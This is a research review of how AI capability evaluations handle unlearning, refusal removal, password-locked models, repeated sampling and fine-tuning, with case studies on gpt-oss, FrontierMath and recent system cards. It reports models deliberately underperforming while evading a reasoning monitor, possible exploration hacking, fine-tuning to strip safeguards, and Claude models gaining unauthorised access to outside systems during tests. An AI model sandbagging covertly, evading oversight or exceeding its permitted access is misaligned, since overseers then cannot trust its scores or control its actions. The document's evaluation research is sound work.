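Developers sometimes use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge was gone by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and asking it about others.

This test only works if the facts used for retraining give no clues to the facts used for testing. One of the researchers' sets contained the years of major twentieth-century events, since knowing the year of one event does not generally reveal the year of another. The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, targeting all the facts in a set. They then retrained the model on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others.

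For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining. The tests were multiple-choice, so part of that figure comes from guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned models would have scored at least about 70%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. However, Deeb and Roger did not sample written answers, so their results don't show how many attempts the unlearned models would have needed to produce these facts unaided.

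The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, making them easier to remove. If so, an unlearning method that passes a test on newly taught facts may still fail on knowledge from pretraining.

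They also hid some people's birthdays while leaving others accessible, and made sure that the hidden ones remained in the weights. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. So retraining could undo suppression of individual facts as well as of a whole topic, at least in this artificial setting.

Later work found that the retraining data need not contain any of the removed facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text can restore unlearned content, largely because the two have similar sentence structure. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), even training on unrelated logical clauses restored an erased clause, mainly by reversing the weight changes that had erased it.

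By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data resisted training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. A model that never learned a fact and a model that learned to suppress it can both score zero, but the second may recover the fact when trained on data that doesn't contain it.

### Why suppression can be cheap to undo

These experiments show that a low sampled success rate can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that something is suppressing it. The rule of three gives the same bound in both cases. A thousand failures put an upper bound on the model's current success rate, but they do not show how much training it would take to change that rate.

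Suppose a lock reduces a model's success rate from 50% to one in a billion. Fine-tuning that removes the lock makes success 500 million times as likely, so M in the bound p1 ≤ M × p0 has to be at least that large, even if the fine-tuning run used little compute.

The steering results suggest why so little training can be enough. In Le and colleagues' models, changing a few internal directions restored performance across a whole set of questions. If many answers depend on the same directions, training on a demonstration that changes them for one problem can also restore performance on the rest. A very low starting success rate does not prevent this, because supervised fine-tuning does not require the model to sample the answer first.

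Suppression can also be unintentional. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can suppress abilities from pretraining, and that asking in other ways can recover them. Developers often suppress abilities deliberately on dangerous subjects, by training models to refuse or by unlearning. A low pass@k is therefore least trustworthy on these subjects, where safety evaluators most want to rely on it. Sampling a checkpoint from before the safety training helps, but only evaluators with access to one can do this.

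### How far planted locks can be trusted

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that abilities hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Their models had practised the good behaviour during the same training that taught them to hide it, so it may have remained unusually easy to elicit. The lock could also be a simple rule about a phrase in the prompt, while a natural failure might depend on the context in much more complicated ways.

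Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a toy task of applying functions in sequence, with the lock included in the training data. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but the number was still small. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about its situation might adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities, which a password-locked model does not do. *Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 ICML paper, suggests that a model might also hold back during training.

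Planted locks test methods for recovering hidden abilities. If a method cannot recover an ability known to be present, its failure to find another ability is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Varying the lock makes the test more demanding. Prompting failed on Cedar, demonstrations from other tasks failed on Oak, and the new form of steering failed on a circuit-broken model. All of these methods might have looked reliable if each team had tested only the easiest lock. A method that passes several such tests may still fail on a kind of lock that nobody has tried.

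A single counterexample, even an artificial one, is enough to refute the general claim that pass@k limits what fine-tuning can elicit. The objection therefore matters more when an evaluator has to decide how likely a particular release is to contain a hidden dangerous ability, and these experiments provide no estimate of that likelihood.

Good demonstrations were the most dependable way to unlock the models, but evaluators will not have them for some tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this could happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. Evaluators would then have to rely on weaker demonstrations or reinforcement learning, both of which were less reliable in these experiments.

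## Tests and forecasts on released models

The main public evidence on deliberately dangerous fine-tuning of a released model is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues use a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer measures the risk by training its own model to be as dangerous as possible, and keeps the resulting weights private.

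The researchers imagined an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which is probably better than what most attackers would have. They trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, but not for AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

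They first removed the refusals by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Real users also do this, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### Biology: refusals and a browser

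For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training questions came from public and in-house biology and chemistry datasets. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so they also trained it to find errors that o3, a closed OpenAI reasoning model, had inserted into existing protocols.

The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on their four main tests.

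| Test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | above the baseline (the release scored 0) |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | one point above o3 |
| Errors in protocols, short answers | 54% | below the baseline and below o3 |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished protocols | set by 12 PhD biologists | below o3, above other open-weight models |

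On the long written answers, a ceiling measured on the released model would have failed, because refusals kept its score at zero and fine-tuning raised it above the experts' score. The increase looks less striking beside other open-weight models, since DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss once the experimenters had got around those models' refusals.

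Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. An evaluator could have accounted for both by removing the refusals and supplying a browser before counting successes. It is unknown whether the fully trained model would have stayed below the ceiling measured that way, because the biology experiments used majority voting instead of pass@k. Several copies of the model answered each multiple-choice question and the most popular answer counted, but adding more copies did not help. Voting can fail even when pass@k is high. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among many copies will nearly always be wrong, although pass@10 is 97%.

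Wallace and colleagues also did no further pretraining on biology, although OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. As an indirect check, they gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a model without the same cut. The two models had similar biology scores, which suggests that an attacker would not gain much quickly from extra biology documents. They still list restoring the filtered documents as something that might have produced further gains.

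### Hacking: a small gain and a long curve

The hacking tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, competition exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges that were rated high-school or college level or had no difficulty rating, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model had a terminal and a browser. Because many solutions are online, the researchers blocked every website they could find that contained one.

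Training slightly raised the score on professional hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Browsing and the removal of refusals had helped in biology, but here the original model never refused a hacking task, and the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases. Browsing turned up something useful 4% of the time.

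Their scoring of the challenges may have hidden some of the gain. They calculated their error bars by recomputing pass@12, so a challenge apparently counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. If training raised the success rate on a challenge from 20% to 60%, its pass@12 would rise only from 93% to nearly 100%. Comparing pass@12 scores is therefore a poor way to detect a gain in reliability.

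Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. In one, the model proposed several next actions at each step and picked the best. In another, they fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3. The fine-tuning result suggests that gpt-oss didn't have a hacking ability locked in the same way as the models with planted locks, since a single good demonstration had unlocked many of those. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the solutions used for fine-tuning came from easier challenges than the ones in the test.

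Repeated sampling promised much more. Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α describes how much each further attempt helps. If α is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. From the fit they estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would solve 75% of the professional set. To see how slow that is, suppose p were 20%. With α equal to 1, seven attempts would be enough to pass 75%. Needing 367 implies an α of about 0.3.

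They interpret a low α as correlation between attempts, but a mix of easy and hard challenges also flattens the curve, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for other tasks. The exact figure deserves little weight, since the caption of the accompanying chart gives hundreds of attempts to reach 50%, not 75%. The formula also always approaches 100% as k grows, so using it assumes that the model can eventually solve every challenge.

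If the fit is roughly right, pass@367 was far above anything fine-tuning achieved on the first 12 attempts. So with refusals removed, there is no sign that fine-tuning gpt-oss would exceed a ceiling set at a few hundred samples. Some attackers could also use the samples directly. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group working offline, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

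The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must carry out a sequence of steps to reach a goal. Four were rated easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues consider a poor score here a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks alone. But a score of zero puts only a weak bound on a model's success rate. If each model had 12 attempts at each range, the 95% upper limit for any one range would be 22%. The score also counts only complete runs, so it doesn't show how many of the steps a model managed.

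### Why gpt-oss is an easy case for the ceiling

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning that included coding and tool use, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on hacking did little. For the same reason, their result is little evidence about a base model, or about a release whose developer stopped training early. An adversary could still make the gains on those models that OpenAI had already made on gpt-oss.

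Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues describe were not specific to hacking. The model misjudged how long its tools would take, gave up too soon on promising approaches and sometimes ignored hints. Training on a few hundred hacking puzzles seems poorly suited to fixing these problems. Later OpenAI models did much better on tests of this kind. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI pointed in particular to the models' ability to work alone for longer. The models, and possibly the challenges, differ from those in the gpt-oss study, but an adversary could plausibly gain more from long training on ordinary software work, which a computer can grade, than from more puzzles. Wallace and colleagues did not test this.

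Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that their hacking data contained many cryptography puzzles but no newly discovered flaws in real software, and that their agents used simple tools. Other research teams have got better results from agents that delegate parts of a task to one another. Tse and colleagues think a worst-case test should also include model merging, distillation and direct edits to the weights, along with fine-tuning.

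OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" danger level in biology or hacking even after this training. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the study's method from an early draft. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The most useful missing information about the ceiling itself is a list of results for each challenge, which would show whether the trained model solved any that the original had failed hundreds of times.

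### Other open-weight models in 2026

No other developer seems to have published a comparable test of its own release. The closest substitutes are projects that train open models for security work, and government tests of models as released.

*Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports a much larger gain than OpenAI found. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B with GRPO to plan authorised security tests raised its score on one capture-the-flag benchmark from 72% to 86%. In a separate set of challenges, its successes rose from 5 to 17, slightly above GPT-5's total. The 14-billion-parameter model may have had more room to improve than gpt-oss. The original model might also have reached 17 with enough attempts, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning exceeded the limit estimated from many samples. It does show that a small gain on one developer's model doesn't predict the gain on another.

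The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training recipe. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares several open models with versions given further training focused on coding. On interactive hacking challenges, this training sometimes made the models clearly better and sometimes substantially worse, depending on whether the data taught the security reasoning that the challenges needed. An evaluator who tries one recipe and sees no improvement therefore has little evidence about what the best recipe would achieve.

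In the same project, the base model's attempts were not independent on a test that involved reproducing known software flaws. It kept resubmitting candidate answers and often used the checker's response to guide its next try.

In July 2026, the British and American government institutes for AI security tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step cyber range, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for hacking. The best closed models finished the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

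An evaluator who ran three attempts instead of ten would have had a 70% chance of missing Kimi K3's one success. They could then have reported a success rate of zero, as in the gpt-oss study, for a model that can do the whole task. The average number of steps completed is less likely to mislead, since the model gets about halfway even in its failed attempts.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved developing exploits for known flaws in a browser component. It never reached the most severe outcome, which the best closed models reached on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 apparently had one attempt at each task, and one failure rules out only a success rate above 95% on that task.

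UK AISI and CAISI did not fine-tune the model, so their results are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could do. Their range also differs from OpenAI's five, so the results can't be compared with the gpt-oss zeros to measure progress. The range was easier than a real network, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### A sampled cap on FrontierMath

The best-documented attempt to forecast progress from repeated sampling uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished math problems written by professional mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to problems that could take a specialist days, and Tier 4 is harder. Answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare.

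In October 2025, the best score from a single run on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) examined how much repeated runs would raise that score. Epoch AI reasoned that if a current model can find the idea for a solution even once, a later model will probably find it reliably. It ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times, with ten times the usual token limit, and compared the results with 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can search the web. The table gives the percentage of the 290 problems that each model solved at least once.

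| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 35 | 39 | 43 | 45 | 46 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 27 | 34 | 40 | 45 | 49 | |

Each doubling of the number of attempts raised GPT-5's success rate by about one percentage point less than the doubling before. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would gain another half a point at 64 attempts and nothing after that, so Epoch AI estimated that it would level off below 50%.

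As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. It solved none of them. This rules out a large reserve of problems that GPT-5 would solve with a few more attempts, but little else. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would succeed in one attempt in 1,024, and Epoch AI would still consider the problem within reach. If all ten problems had been like this, there would have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed. Success was also less likely on these ten than on a typical problem GPT-5 had failed, because every other model had failed them too.

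Epoch AI then pooled all 127 of its runs, which came from several developers' models. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Most of the models solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web. Here again, a new tool helped more than many extra attempts.

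Epoch AI got from 57% to a cap of 70% by adding 1 point for more runs of GPT-5, 6 for more runs of ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the other models, assuming that each group would solve different new problems. It allowed another 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve the remaining 20% or so of FrontierMath.

Epoch AI called this guesswork, and the numbers are very sensitive to the choice of curve. The successive gains for ChatGPT Agent were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. If each gain is one point smaller than the last, about 6 points remain. But the same four numbers fit equally well if each gain is five-sixths of the last, and then about 20 points remain. Because the estimate enters the sum twice, that change alone would lift the pooled cap from 70% to 98%. OpenAI assumed in its curve for hacking that every challenge would eventually be solved,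 while Epoch AI assumed that progress would stop. The observed attempts could not show whether either assumption was right, and Singh and Singh proved that they generally can't.

### What happened to the cap

On June 12, 2026, less than eight months later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Tiers 1 to 3 score was 17 points above the cap. Epoch AI had separately projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026, but progress was faster.

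However, the 87% is for a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems that Epoch AI corrected and 5 that it removed, together 43% of the original 300. A month earlier, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page had reported that fatal errors had been flagged in about a third of the problems so far. The allowance of 10% was far too small. Models scored higher across the board on the corrected version, so part of the rise since October came from correcting the test.

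As of October 2025, no model had solved 125 of the 290 problems, which is also 43%. The published totals don't show how many of the unsolved problems were faulty, but some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times may have been impossible to pass. Anthropic's advice to suspect the task when a strong model never succeeds would have applied here, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems.

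Tier 4 offers a cleaner comparison for one model release. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro on the 48 problems in the original version. Before that run, all models together had solved 13 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (31%).

Of those 15 problems, 11 were among the 13 that some earlier model had solved at least once, and 4 had not been solved before. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore solved 85% of the previously solved problems and 11% of the others. Earlier successes were a very good guide to which problems would become reliable next, but they did not limit what the model could solve. OpenAI had access to 28 of the Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but this does not explain the result, because the model did better on the other 20.

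Models soon solved the rest of Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which on a set of this size means it missed about one problem. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published in September 2026 by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem too.

### Why later models do not test the fine-tuning bound

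This doesn't prove that training can go far beyond what sampling finds, because the models that passed the cap were not fine-tuned copies of the models that Epoch AI had sampled. Claude Fable 5 can't have started from GPT-5's weights, since it comes from a different company. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2 Pro is closer to GPT-5, but it may also have a different base model, and a new base model can bring knowledge and skills that no amount of fine-tuning would have added to the old one.

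Epoch AI's cap was also a claim about the models available in October 2025. Running GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent several thousand more times on the corrected problems could refute it, but results from a better model released in June could not.

The later scores show that such a forecast remained a useful guide to what AI in general can do for less than eight months. A better closed model does not directly help someone who has only the gpt-oss weights, but it may help indirectly, because stronger models can write better demonstrations and graders for training the old one. A test that used 2025 models as teachers therefore becomes less reliable over time.

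A real test of the bound has to sample and fine-tune the same model. gpt-oss would suit this well because anyone can download it and remove its refusals. Researchers would first need to audit the answer key for a set of harmless programming or mathematics tasks, then sample several hundred attempts at each task. Next, they would train the same model as hard as they could and compare its first-attempt success on each task with the earlier pass@k. Outside researchers would have to do this training themselves, because OpenAI did not release its maliciously fine-tuned versions.

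## How developers and regulators use repeated sampling and fine-tuning now

Routine safety testing is quite different from that experiment. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a closed model released in September, some hacking tests allow four or five attempts per task. OpenAI tested either the finished model or a version without refusals. When it used several attempts, it was mostly trying to show what the model could do, and a few attempts are enough for that.

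### A few attempts, used to show ability

In one of the tests, SRE-Bench, the model must work out how 262 compiled files function without seeing the source code. The files come from 19 privately written programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the files within four attempts, failing on only about two, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. Four failures on a file are consistent with a success rate of up to 53%, so they are poor evidence that Astra can't solve it. OpenAI didn't need such evidence, because it was checking whether Astra had reached "Critical", its highest danger level, in hacking.

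ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in a browser component, also gives credit for partial progress. OpenAI makes five attempts at each flaw and counts how many of 16 milestones the model reached in any of them. One attempt that reaches all 16 is enough to earn full marks for the flaw. This is close to the step-by-step measurement that long tasks need. Astra earned full marks on every flaw, although OpenAI warns that the model may have memorized some of them from its training data.

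Irregular, an outside security firm, reported results for two models on ten long hacking scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of all attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and succeeded in 27%. Astra solved 50% more scenarios than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its overall success rate was more than twice as high.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas, and it succeeded against both. One verified success is stronger evidence of danger than any pass@k curve, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Before the release, OpenAI had already announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that level. It therefore treated not being able to show that the model lacked the capability as a reason for caution.

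OpenAI also uses repeated attempts to test safeguards. An automated attacker tries to talk the model into giving harmful help, and for a budget of n attempts the model passes only if it resists all n. The model's pass rate is one minus the attacker's pass@n. The attacker can adapt to the model's answers but can't train the model, so the tests don't show how well the safeguards would hold up if someone stole the weights.

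### Three ways to count a refusal

Testers correct for refusals in different ways. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer in its tests for the High level in biology, which is one level below Critical. It calls the result "a conservative upper bound on performance".

The correction matters most on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI takes as the expert level, but it scored 90% with refusals counted as successes. That works out to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The 90% is an upper bound on the score Astra could reach if its refusals were removed, provided that this changes no other answers. Fine-tuning could raise the score further, because someone could also train the model to get the six wrong answers right.

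SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 of 44, or 86%. The conclusion here is the same either way, since both figures are above 80%, but the choice of method could matter a lot for a model that refuses most questions and answers only the easy ones.

The third way is to test a version that doesn't refuse, which developers call helpful-only. OpenAI used one for most of its current tests of the Critical level in biology. In these tests, the model is given part of an unpublished set of experimental results and has to predict the rest. On one protein test, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a second test, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI reports the higher score on each test, as evaluators should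 when an adversary could have either version.

Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of these tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. Refusals can't explain the low scores, since removing them barely changed the results. But OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds were difficult to set, and it expects to revise them. It based them mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Pass@k doesn't apply directly to such tests, because the score measures how close the predictions are to the correct values.

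A low score on its own can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0% on a test that OpenAI is retiring, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. It is unlikely that the newer model just knew less biology. OpenAI found that some earlier checkpoints had worked out part of the answer format from the name of a setting in the test environment, which is one of its stated reasons for retiring the test.

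Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about political influence campaigns in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It reports that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself, and that the released version refused to try. Someone using the ordinary product would face both obstacles, while someone with the weights would face only the model's lack of ability and could try to overcome it with further training.

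### Versions trained for the dangerous task

A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests, but it hasn't been specially trained to do anything dangerous. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that developers underestimate their models by not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous ability. According to the essay, OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports did not make clear that it was doing so.

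One commenter, whose team helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled telling colleagues that the testing would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. The colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually, but almost three years later it was still not the norm. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, since much of the model's later performance comes from the software that people build around it. The reply was that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

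The objection is correct that no test before release can cover everything users will invent. That is a reason for developers to leave a safety margin, but it doesn't justify skipping the training they can already do.

OpenAI's deliberate training of gpt-oss some months later addressed part of the criticism, because it was the kind of test the essay had asked for. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes using prompts and supporting software "where relevant" to bring out the model's abilities. It calls the results a lower bound and says that further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. OpenAI thus concedes the critics' main point about what can be concluded from the scores.

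Treating the two models differently makes some sense, because anyone can fine-tune gpt-oss, while a customer who uses Astra through OpenAI's servers has no access to its weights. That difference disappears if someone steals the weights, and OpenAI's precautions for Astra include encrypting saved copies. A low score on the released product therefore supports a claim about what customers can elicit, but a separate claim about security has to cover anyone who might steal the weights.

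Outside testers are also short of time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a later model, for which the testers had 18 days between first access and their final report. OpenAI gave them several versions of the same checkpoint, including one with no biological safeguards, and advice on how to get the most out of the model. This access was generous by the field's standards, but an adversary with stolen weights would have no deadline.

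The choice of version mattered even within those 18 days. With the external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous benchmark, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. An evaluator who sampled only the update would have seen only refusals, even though the version without safeguards scored about 70%.

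SecureBio ran each of its virology questions at least ten times and reported the average score, about 61%, rather than the share answered correctly at least once. The average is a sensible measure for questions that ask the model to mark every true statement in a list. A list of four statements has only 16 possible answers, so random guessing would find the correct one within ten tries almost half the time.

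Stronger tests also carry risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the released products' hacking safeguards, which Anthropic says is standard for such tests. A mistake like this is more likely to cause damage when a developer makes thousands of attempts with a specially trained model, so developers who improve elicitation also need to isolate their tests better.

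Fine-tuning may soon need less human skill as well. In one of OpenAI's tests, an AI agent gets a small open-weight base model, one GPU and five hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark. The agent earns full marks if the result matches the instruction-tuned version made by the base model's developer. If agents become good at this, an adversary's inexperience in training models will be a weaker reason to expect only a small gain from fine-tuning.

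### Hidden ability and hidden reasoning

All of these corrections assume that the model is trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed. The same monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

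OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The experiment showed no sign that Astra underperforms unless someone asks it to. If a model did underperform without being asked, more samples would not reveal it, but the kind of fine-tuning that unlocked most of the password-locked models might.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that awareness of being tested, or deliberate underperformance, could be distorting scores on the High-level biology tests. The scores had fallen slightly from the previous model's, but a small drop can have many causes, so this remains a suspicion.

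### A margin for later improvements

METR's older proposal was to add a safety margin because tests fall short of what later users will achieve. The margin should cover improvements the developer makes before the next round of tests and work by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

To estimate how large it should be, METR measured the effect of different improvements on GPT-4 in 2024 experiments. The models are now outdated, but the experiments are still a rare attempt to quantify the gap. METR used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, system administration and web research. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, enough for its performance to level off.

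With a simple supporting program, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts and tools. In its most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, fine-tuned on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked the best. This is best-of-k sampling applied to single steps instead of whole attempts. The agent raised the score from about 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

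So the right margin depends heavily on the starting model. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous at 50% on such a test, and the model scores 30%. A margin of eight points would leave it well below the threshold at 38%, but the 26 points METR calculated for OpenAI's own training of the base model would put it above, at 56%. METR recommended teaching a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. It also tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are harder to get after competent training, which is consistent with the gpt-oss results for hacking.

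METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, which limited it to supervised training. METR spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the gap between 5% and 30% may overstate what training added. It also chose tasks that agents of that generation had some chance of completing, and it expected considerable room for further improvement.

Google DeepMind's approach includes a different kind of margin. Shah and colleagues would tie each dangerous ability to a score on a set of tests, forecast when a model will reach that score, and prepare safeguards before then. When testing the safeguards, they would compensate for an attacker's greater effort by giving their own testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser settings. The equivalent for a test of ability would be to give evaluators more attempts, better tools or more training than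 a real adversary could manage. Google DeepMind has not settled how much elicitation is enough, and Shah and colleagues add that researchers can't yet convert a measure of how hard an ability is to reach into a measure of overall risk.

### What governments ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official standard for elicitation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, to bring out a model's abilities, and at least to match what realistic misusers could do. It doesn't specify how many attempts or how much training to use.

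Matching a realistic misuser requires different tests for different releases. If customers can reach a model only through a company's servers, the test might include many attempts with good tools and whatever fine-tuning the company sells. For open weights, it has to include private fine-tuning, and a pass@k from the unmodified model would not be enough by itself. The standard also doesn't define a realistic misuser, so the company decides, and assuming a seven-figure budget would lead to a very different test than assuming a hobbyist's.

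Government institutes also do some of the testing, usually with little time. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade monitoring before its release but, according to OpenAI, could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 did not include fine-tuning, which is the most relevant kind of elicitation for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it.

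### How much still rests on inability

Inability arguments are becoming harder to make for the strongest models. OpenAI no longer makes one for hacking, and in biology it makes one only for the Critical level. In September it judged GPT-6 Astra below the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out 75 days later, and according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level. The September judgement could still be correct, since it concerned an earlier model, but the 75-day gap gives developers a rough idea of how long such a finding stays useful for planning.

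Anthropic's argument about misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, also begins with a limit on what the models can do. In the relevant part of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It acknowledges that these abilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

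In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

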